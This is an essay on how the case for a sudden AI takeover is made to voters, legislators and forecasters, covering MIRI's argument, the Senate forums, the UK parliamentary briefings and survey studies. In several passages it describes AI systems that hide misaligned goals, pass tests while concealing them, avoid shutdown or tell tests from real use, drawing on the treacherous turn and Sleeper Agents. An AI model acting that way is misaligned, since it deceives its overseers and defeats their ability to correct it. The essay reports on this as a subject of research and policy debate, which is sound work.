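# Persuading the public and policymakers that AI could take over suddenly: what works, what fails and why

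## The argument for a sudden takeover and the audiences it is put to

Some AI researchers argue that a very capable AI system could quickly gain decisive control over humanity, with little usable warning. The best-known version of this sudden-takeover argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now presses it on governments. For years the argument circulated mostly among philosophers and programmers. Since 2023 advocates have put it to voters, legislators and ministers, and researchers have begun to measure how those audiences respond. Whether the argument persuades people is a separate question from whether it is correct, but the two are connected because, if it is correct, there may be few visible signs beforehand, and most people want to see such signs before they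 act.

### The steps

MIRI's *The Problem*, written for readers outside the field, lays out the reasoning at length. It comes down to five steps.

1. AI comes to exceed humans at almost all cognitive tasks, which would make it a superintelligence. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
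2. Its makers cannot reliably set its goals. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting a very large network until its outputs score well, which shapes behaviour in training and leaves open what the system will pursue elsewhere. MIRI compares this with evolution: natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, and along the way it produced a taste for sugar and fat that once tracked good nutrition and now sells junk food.
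3. A system with the wrong goals gains from hiding them. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more resources. Developers who noticed a mismatch would retrain the system or shut it down, so cooperation is the better strategy until humans can no longer interfere.
4. Its abilities grow quickly. Once AI can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
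5. Humans cannot correct the error in time. Engineers normally build a thing, watch it fail and fix it. Here the most instructive failure comes after the system has become able to resist the fix.

When MIRI describes an AI as having goals or hiding something, it means only that the system persistently steers events toward a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, keeps steering toward a win when an unexpected reply makes it change its plan.

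MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. That figure is a judgement, and people who share much of MIRI's reasoning give different ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer whom MIRI quotes in support, has put the chance at 10% over 20 years and, in 2024, at more than 50%.

The argument that a takeover would be sudden depends mostly on the claim about speed, and much of the disagreement is about that claim. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reviewing the field for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, treat power-seeking by AI and rapid progress after human-level AI as two separate arguments, and a listener can accept one without the other. A commenter on the version of *The Problem* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that its conclusions rely on a very fast takeoff, but did not raise that objection to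 the weaker claim that AI looks extremely dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasons people give in debates about AI risk, records ten speakers who see no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Two more expect gradual, human-guided development to produce the necessary controls along the way, and two think physical and infrastructural limits rule out a fast takeover. (These counts come from one collection of debates, so they are a poor guide to how common each objection is.) On physical limits, MIRI concedes that a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than humans would still have to wait for its experiments, but expects it to find ways of needing fewer of them.

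### Gradual loss of control, and misuse

Officials usually hear the sudden-takeover argument mixed in with two other worries. One is gradual loss of control, in which humans lose influence to AI step by step over years, without any system having to plot against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people to work, spend and pay taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens represented, and a company that kept humans in charge would lose to one that didn't. The outcome could be as bad as that of a sudden takeover, with humans permanently losing control and possibly going extinct.

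This picture is the newer of the two. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of it, traces the conventional sudden accounts to the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the sudden kind "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock makes them collapse. The accumulative kind also ends in collapse, but people could see the institutions weakening beforehand.

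Misuse requires a human culprit, such as a criminal who uses AI to write malicious code or a group that uses it to work toward a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, separates misuse from malfunctions, which include loss of control. The evidence for the two differs a lot. The report describes the evidence on AI's role in cybersecurity as robust, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers from future capabilities.

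The remedies differ too. Criminal law and export controls already exist for misuse, and a government gradually losing control to AI could in principle watch the trend and adjust. If the sudden-takeover argument is right, a government that failed to prevent a takeover could not try again.

### Why suddenness is hard to argue for

A discontinuous risk, one that arrives suddenly rather than as a trend people can watch and correct, leaves those warning about it with little evidence to show. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes how this could happen. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents, critics predict disaster, and then accidents decline as the systems get smarter. People draw the lesson, which seems reasonable, that smarter AI is safer AI. Anyone still warning of danger must then contend with a record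 of false alarms, a good safety trend and a large industry. Then a system that has become strong enough stops cooperating, "without warning or provocation". Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

The obvious reply is to test the system in a sealed environment and release it only after it has behaved well many times. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, points out that the treacherous turn blocks this inference, because a system with something to hide would behave well in the tests too. A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Updating means changing a belief, or its strength, in response to new information, and the rule for how far to move after a passed test is:

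odds of concealment afterwards = odds of concealment before × P(pass if concealing) ÷ P(pass if safe)

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe system passes a test 99 times in 100, and an unsafe system that is good at hiding it passes 98 times. A pass then multiplies the odds of concealment by 98/99, which barely changes them.

Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with one in theology. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so no amount of suffering counts as evidence against God's existence. Danaher is sympathetic to the worry about AI, and thinks the parallel could either reduce the argument to absurdity or add a reason to take it seriously. The parallel is mostly a disadvantage for anyone trying to win over a legislator, because an advocate who is asked what test result would change their mind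 may have to answer that none would.

That answer goes too far. A system can hide its goals only once it is good at hiding, so weaker systems should make clumsy attempts first, and MIRI points to some. In "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a model that researchers had trained with secret instructions reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI complains that such incompetence reassures observers.

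In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that would matter in a takeover, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. The overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, with four weakly positive assessments, one weakly negative, and two based on studies too flawed to rely on.

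No study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to produce such a study for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of a takeover would require letting one happen. The sample used by Uuk and colleagues stops at systems from mid-2025, so one finding may be out of date. They judged that the evidence leaned against systems having situational awareness, an understanding of their own circumstances that they would need to know when to hide. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, describes models that can distinguish tests from real use as increasingly common.

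The same report calls the official's side of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society exposed. MIRI holds that "wait and see" is probably not survivable. To an official who has spent a career matching responses to proven harm, that amounts to a request to give up that method.

### How the argument reached governments

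In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of Meta's leaders signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement was kept short because, according to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short sentence might "open up discussion".

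The sentence's brevity helped it gather signatures, but it contains none of the five steps. A signatory could have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence or an AI-designed pathogen, so the list doesn't show how many experts expect a sudden takeover.

Senators heard the fuller argument on 6 December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was the eighth in a series that, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), took place behind closed doors. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked for "concrete and sober terms" and "specific policy solutions". He also asked the speakers for new metaphors to replace the usual comparisons to fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons, the kind of comparison the extinction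 statement had relied on.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was among the guests. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that developers will probably soon build AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks, that doing so with anything like today's understanding will lead to loss of control, and that the United States can act now to reduce the danger. He granted that present-day systems posed no existential threat, but called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. As part of his support, he cited his wife's graphic design business, which image generators looked likely to put out of business.

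The statement barely covers two of the five steps. It doesn't mention an AI concealing its goals. On speed, it includes the observation that machines tend to pass human ability quickly once engineers automate a task, but omits the loop in which AI improves AI. Senators who read it got a strong case for expecting to lose control, but a weaker case that this would happen without warning.

The smallest requests to Congress were for a registry of advanced AI chips and more money to enforce export controls. A senator could have supported the registry without having an opinion about extinction. A larger request was for an office with power to license frontier AI development. The largest was for an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe.

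Other guests disagreed with the premise. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Haven (2023), in *Written Statement*, speaking for the research institute Data & Society, urged senators to start with the harms AI was already doing to Americans, and Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, called talk of developers playing God misleading. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the guests were divided. Bourgon told the paper there was general acknowledgment that "even today, there are challenges that need to be addressed", which is a much weaker claim than that AI could cause extinction.

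Eighteen months later, official interest had declined. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a sceptical commentary, described policymakers as "inclined to dismiss these concerns as overblown and speculative" and noted with approval that the 2025 AI summit in Paris had moved away from such concerns.

### Who has to do what

Advocates want different things from different audiences. They ask the general public to take the danger seriously and to tell their elected representatives that they do. They want signatures, bills and votes from legislators. Most legislators hear only what their staffers, the aides who brief them, pass on, so advocates need staffers to grant a meeting and summarise the argument accurately. Ministers can negotiate with other governments, and civil servants can write rules and run testing institutes. Advocates ask AI researchers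 both to check the steps of the argument and to endorse it publicly, because the other audiences rely on their judgement. How far any listener follows the argument depends partly on the claim's shock level, which is how far it lies beyond what that person already finds thinkable. It also depends on the inferential distance, which is the number of unfamiliar steps between what the person accepts and the conclusion.

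An advocate also has to choose a framing, meaning which aspect of the issue to put first, such as jobs, national security or extinction. A framing can change how people answer a question about AI without changing the issue's salience, which is how high they rank it among the problems they think are important. Plenty of people who call AI dangerous would still rank the cost of living well above it.

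"It worked" can mean four different things. A changed belief requires the least from people. In a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's press release, 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, but they didn't have to act on that view. A changed priority means the issue now ranks higher among those competing for attention. A public commitment is an act that others can hold an official to, such as signing a statement or sponsoring a bill. A law binds companies or agencies whatever their staff believe. Bourgon's invitation to the Senate was a form of access rather than one of these four outcomes.

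Legislators can also vote for a law on loss of control while thinking a sudden takeover absurd, because the term covers more than that. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, report and respond to, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. By the paper's own definition, people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence.

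## Where technical listeners and officials stop following the argument

Long before warning governments about superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build it as quickly as possible, and wrote advice on how to discuss it without frightening people off. Much of that advice is in *The Plan to Singularity*, a manifesto from around the start of 2000. Yudkowsky was looking for donors and programmers, and hoped the subject would never become a matter of public policy. He has since reversed that aim, but MIRI now faces the same difficulty with legislators, because the conclusion sounds absurd to many people before they have heard the reasoning.

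### How far ahead of an audience to speak

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", which runs from SL0 to SL4:

- SL0 is the technology of everyday life. Most people are here.
- SL1 is the visible frontier, which in 1999 meant things like virtual reality.
- SL2 is the stock of ordinary science fiction, such as very long lives and travel between planets.
- SL3 includes molecular nanotechnology and AI equal to a human.
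- SL4 is AI far beyond the human level, and the end of life as people know it.

A person's shock level is the highest level on the scale that they can consider calmly, which may be well below the highest they have heard of. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re*, a mailing-list message, complained that nearly everyone was instead using the scale to describe what fascinated them. The distinction matters for AI because most people have seen a machine uprising in a film, but very few could discuss one seriously in a committee room.

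The main rule in *The Plan to Singularity* is to avoid jumps of more than two levels. An introductory article for readers at SL1 or SL2 could mention AI and nanotechnology, but should leave out the positive feedback by which smarter minds build still smarter ones. That feedback is what would make a takeover sudden. Bourgon's statement to the Senate also left it out, whether or not for this reason. An advocate who follows the rule with an ordinary audience therefore describes the danger without explaining what makes it urgent.

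Yudkowsky saw the problem and allowed exceptions. He thought so little could be said about superintelligence to people below SL3 that advocates might eventually have to expose the general public to a jump of three levels. For writers short of space, he suggested a single line pointing out how fast computers improve and asking "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?"

More shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. In *Memetics*, a list of ten mock commandments, Yudkowsky (2000) tells advocates to give listeners enough shock to feel it, but not so much that they run "screaming into the night". Advocates may also soften the message, as long as someone who reads a gentle introduction and then the full argument doesn't feel that the introduction was a lie. They can leave the details vague, but they can't describe a mild future that they don't believe in. By that standard,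 an advocate who expects extinction can open a meeting with job losses, but can't let the official leave thinking that jobs were the main worry.

The two-level rule is only a rule of thumb from someone who wrote for technology enthusiasts. The closest thing to a measurement is Yudkowsky's estimate, based on a personal website, that an article needs at least 1,000 real readers to produce one helpful recruit. He guesses that readers already at SL2 or SL3 "should" do about ten times better.

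The scale also doesn't measure whether someone believes a scenario will happen. A self-described former enthusiast, commenting on the forum post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, but said this "doesn't mean I believe it's actually going to happen". According to the Foresight Institute's note *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, people can recognise their own level because those below it seem boring and those above it look "flaky". So a low shock level may explain why a listener dismisses the argument unheard, but it can't explain why someone hears it out calmly and disagrees.

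### Missing steps

Yudkowsky's later idea, inferential distance, is about the steps needed to reach the conclusion. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), he proposes that people underestimate this distance because humans evolved in bands of at most 200, where everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to explain where it was, but not what an oasis was or why water is good to drink. This evolutionary explanation would be hard to test, but the practical warning doesn't depend on it. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* gives the example of a biologist, who could easily explain evolution to a physicist because the physicist already has most of the concepts needed.

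A shocking conclusion and a long explanation are separate obstacles for listeners. An asteroid strike is appalling but takes one sentence to explain, while a change to pension accounting shocks nobody and can take an afternoon. The sudden-takeover argument has both problems, and fixing one does not fix the other.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes working as a policy advisor at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI. García Martínez advises never telling a parliamentarian that AI systems can scheme before explaining how companies make them. Someone who thinks programmers write an AI line by line will take a deceptive AI to be a bug or a fairy tale, since whoever wrote the deception could delete it. Such a listener first needs to know that AI is, in ControlAI's phrase, "grown, not built," meaning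 that developers train a network on data and can't tell how it works by inspecting the result.

Listeners also have to be able to repeat the argument. A parliamentarian who supports a campaign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues in their own words. García Martínez warns that a dense argument can persuade people in the moment and be forgotten soon after. *The Plan to Singularity* makes the same point about readers, who can follow a careful argument but can't be expected to repeat all of it to their friends. Staffers shorten the argument before the politician hears it, and if they leave out the step about training, the politician hears something that sounds like a fairy tale.

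### What six uncertain steps add up to

Even a listener who follows every step may reasonably doubt the conclusion. Take the five steps that MIRI's argument comes down to and add a sixth, that a system humans can't correct would actually be able to seize control and would do it. Suppose a legislator gives each step an 80% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six are true is

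0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

or 26%. The legislator has agreed with the advocate six times and should still think that the conclusion is probably false. The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. At 95% per step it is 74%, and at 70% per step it is 12%.

There are good replies to this. The most important is that the steps aren't independent. The correct formula is

P(all six) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

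and so on to the sixth. Each figure after the first should be the chance of that step in a world where the earlier ones have already turned out true. Those chances may be much higher than 80%, because the steps have causes in common. If intelligence turns out to be easy to increase, for instance, both superintelligence and a rapid rise to it become more likely.

In an invented example, the legislator thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is the kind of technology for which each step has a 95% chance of holding, and a 30% chance that it is a less dangerous kind for which each step has a 45% chance. Averaged over the two, each step still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all six hold is now 0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶, or about 52%, twice the 26% found by multiplying the six 80% chances together. If we know only that each step has an 80% chance, the chance that all six hold could be anything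 from 0 to 80%.

Another reply is that the argument doesn't need every step. A system doesn't need to hide its goals if its makers notice them and release it anyway. Humans could also lose control slowly. Dropping the step about speed leaves five steps, which at 80% each give a probability of 33%. But that is the probability of losing control at any speed, so it supports the general worry about AI more than the claim that a takeover would be sudden.

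The multiplication can also be run backwards. Suppose that humanity survives only if six safeguards all work, and each has an 80% chance. Then survival gets 26%, by the same arithmetic and with the same flaw. So multiplying can't decide between the two sides, because the answer depends on which outcome a person treats as the default and which one has to be argued for. (And 26% would be a terrible number. Nobody would open a bridge that had a 26% chance of falling down.)

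### Where officials stop

García Martínez met more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Eight other meetings were with staffers alone. García Martínez, an advocate, recalled the objections below from those meetings, without counts. They include only what people voiced, and García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, though staffers are more candid.

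Many listeners got stuck at the first step because the AI they had used was unimpressive. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for basic tasks. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Most people judge most technologies by the products they have seen, and this usually works. Parliamentarians who had asked a chatbot for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but García Martínez didn't think it gave them much sense of what might follow. Chatbots have improved a great deal since those meetings, so this objection should be weaker now, though people who use them only for basic tasks will mostly notice improvements in those tasks.

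Another parliamentarian accepted that a company might build something dangerous and replied that "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always function perfectly. Most people will admit that they don't, but a board that misses ordinary failures might still notice one that would kill its own members. A better answer is that a board relies on information from managers and tests, and a system that was good at hiding its goals would pass the tests. However, that answer only works on someone who already accepts that an AI could hide things.

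Some listeners don't accept that an AI could scheme, because they assume it would have to be conscious or evil. This misunderstanding is the easiest of the objections to correct. To scheme, a system needs only to work out that doing what its developers intend isn't the best way to reach its own long-term goals. García Martínez recommends explaining this before the subject of scheming comes up. MIRI's example of the chess program Stockfish could illustrate it.

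Others accepted the danger but despaired of doing anything about it. One reply was that governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, so they had no hope of controlling something as powerful as AI. García Martínez answers that this is exactly why governments should act before a technology is released, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards. This is a sound argument for acting early, but it doesn't address the doubt about whether the state is competent to act. To address that, an advocate would have to propose a measure that looks enforceable. Other parliamentarians drew the opposite lesson from social media and concluded that governments should plan for a technology's harms before they appear.

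Some also suspected that chief executives talk about extinction to attract investors. This objection challenges the credibility of the people giving the warning, not the steps of the argument. It is awkward for ControlAI, whose briefings open with the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories so that listeners don't have to take a stranger's word for the risk. García Martínez replies that academic scientists have given the same warning, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly.

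The parliamentarians asked whether AI is impressive, whether it can scheme and whether anyone can stop it, but García Martínez records nobody disputing that a capable system could improve quickly. That may be because the pitch didn't dwell on it. The talking points in that account cover how little developers understand their systems and how much freedom those systems are getting, but not the loop in which AI improves AI. About one in three of the lawmakers supported the campaign, including its wording about extinction, without having to take a position on whether extinction would come suddenly.

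### Where forecasters and specialists stop

A 45-minute briefing can't show whether people would be persuaded if they had more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week attempt to find out, in April and May 2023. An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in prediction contests, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested them.

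Participants considered how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100. They read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
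| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Each group's figure changed by a fifth of its starting value, and the groups remained more than a hundredfold apart. Many participants didn't attribute even that change to the arguments they had heard.

Ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the institute's summary did point out at least one gap. The worried group's first point about its own position was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' account of that position left this out. This point multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, rather than those needed for catastrophe, and it may be the part of the worried case that sceptics find hardest to see.

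People who join adversarial collaborations often leave with much the same views, so the small movement doesn't show that the argument is unusually weak. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The comparison is loose because those scholars were describing their own research disputes, without before-and-after numbers. The institute doesn't know whether AI is a special case. It also chose people because they disagreed strongly, and undecided listeners might have moved further.

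In a six-step argument, an ordinary disagreement about every step could produce a gap as wide as 0.12% to 20% and leave two people finding each other's conclusions ridiculous. If you multiply the probabilities, a person who gives each step about 76% ends up at about 20%, while a person who gives each step about 33% ends up at about 0.12%. The forecasters weren't working from these six steps, so this is only arithmetic.

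According to the institute, the two groups disagreed mainly about how long AI will take to far exceed humans at everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it will remain to kill every human, and how well society will respond. Some sceptics argued that a dangerous system would need physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, or that many less common tasks would still require people. The sceptics already accepted that AI could become highly capable. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% from the worried group.

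*Why They Disagree* sorts disputes about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, which helps to separate the two audiences. The belief that scheming requires consciousness is a definitional premise, which an advocate can clear up in a minute. The chicken recipes involve a factual premise, which a demonstration might change. The forecasters differ mostly on causal premises about a situation that hasn't happened yet, and 80 hours of discussion hardly shifted them.

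The sceptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for predicting the future, while the worried group gave them more weight. One commenter on the summary thought this difference followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts that things will go on as before can point to the historical record, but anyone who predicts a break with it has to supply a theory. Another agreed but said this didn't help the case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason to make them. This commenter said that if the case couldn't bring people with excellent forecasting records even to 1 or 2%, that was strong evidence against it.

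The second commenter has a point, but it depends on the superforecasters' track records carrying over to AI. They earned those records on questions that resolve within a few years, where betting on the usual pace of change is normally right. The two groups disagree about whether that habit works as well for a technology with no precedent. It is also unclear whether the worried experts trust long arguments in general or only this one, and the institute lists that as a question for later research.

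The sceptics said that evidence of dangerous abilities in real systems would shift their views. The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

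### Whether suddenness is the sticking point

The widest disagreement in the project was about timing. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 accepts much of the argument but sees almost no urgency in it, so they have little reason to want a law this year.

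The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. Both groups argued from precedent, but the mammal extinctions are better evidence of danger than of speed because they took many human generations.

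People can also take AI seriously without believing in a fast rise. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky conceded to a critic, the philosopher Max More, that a self-improving AI could get stuck, "quite possibly exactly at human intelligence levels". Yudkowsky doubted that it would, but called his claim that only one bottleneck remained on the way to superintelligence "just a guess".

Over a longer period the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the pace. It counted miserable survival, which the question about 2100 did not, and it allowed over 900 more years for something to go wrong. We therefore can't conclude from these answers that sceptics would accept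 a gradual version of the argument and object only to the suddenness. To isolate the effect of suddenness, an experimenter would have to describe the same catastrophe to similar groups of listeners, telling some that it would take a weekend and others that it would take fifty years.

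## What arguments and choice of theme do to public opinion

The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the case for AI catastrophe and barely changed their minds, and most voters will spend only a few minutes on it. Researchers have studied the effect of such brief exposure in two ways. Some ask people how likely a catastrophe is before and after they hear an argument, which measures belief. Others ask which message would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, which measures self-reported motivation. An argument that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

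### One paragraph

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in 2024, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

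In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, in a poll where the average answer was 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers moved up or down at random, a gap this large between the two groups would still appear in about one in 15 polls. This is therefore weak evidence that a one-paragraph argument has any effect.

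One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. They may have rated it as an argument about music, where it is a good one, so the rating doesn't necessarily show that the public can't tell an argument from noise. If so, the ratings don't measure persuasion, and only the before-and-after estimates are useful. Those estimates were also noisy. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

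AI Impacts got its clearest result by accident. In the first round, it listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 only about once in 80 tries, so the fall is better established than the later rise. However, the comparison is between separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups. The fall in the first round is a bad sign for advocates, because voters and legislators who hear the argument in ordinary life will also hear the objections.

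The arguments that raised estimates most were the ones AI Impacts labelled human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed. It described all three as being about normal human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about AI as a hostile or superior newcomer, such as a second intelligent species, ranked lower. Only about 45 people read each argument, and on average nine of them raised their estimates, so the ranking is only weak evidence. If it is right, the public finds it harder to accept the sudden-takeover argument's claim that AI would act as an agent than its claim that events would move fast.

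The argument from expert opinion came last, although it is the one people use most often in public and ControlAI opens its briefings for lawmakers with it. A reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out a likely reason. The text gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is, and many participants had started well above that. Someone who said 24% and trusts experts should therefore lower their estimate after reading it.

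Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, a smaller study, weakly supports this explanation. Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts, and the one on experts' concerns came second. Wilson recruited 20 of the readers from friends and family and paid the other 80 through Prolific, an online panel. The survey took about three minutes on average, and afterwards 79% of readers said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks.

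Differences in the questions explain why Wilson's figure was 79% when only 20% raised their estimates for AI Impacts. Wilson asked people directly whether the reading had affected their concern, and had no control group. Someone who has just read a warning about AI can guess which answer the researcher wants. Asking for the same estimate twice, as AI Impacts did, is a stricter and better test.

Wilson's highest-scoring text was a story about humans gradually losing control to AI. It shifted readers by an average of 1.88, on a scale where 1 means slightly more concerned and 3 means much more. The text on why an AI would take its goals literally and seek power scored 1.24. The differences among the four texts were small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the gradual picture persuades better than the steps leading to a takeover. The top text was also the longest read and the only one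 written as a hypothetical story about losing control, so readers may have responded to its length or form rather than to the gradualness.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people went to a lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at the start and the end, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

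The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and the median's larger rise, from 50% to 70%, was a move of only one range. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not move.

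How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 60% represents only nine people, and the experts' decline only two, so the trend across all the groups is much stronger evidence than any single row. The obvious explanation for the trend is that newcomers were hearing the argument for the first time, while the experts had already taken it into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. The timing of the survey may also have contributed. It asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, so people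 who found the talk surprising may have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand. That would produce some of the trend even if the groups had known the same amount before the talk.

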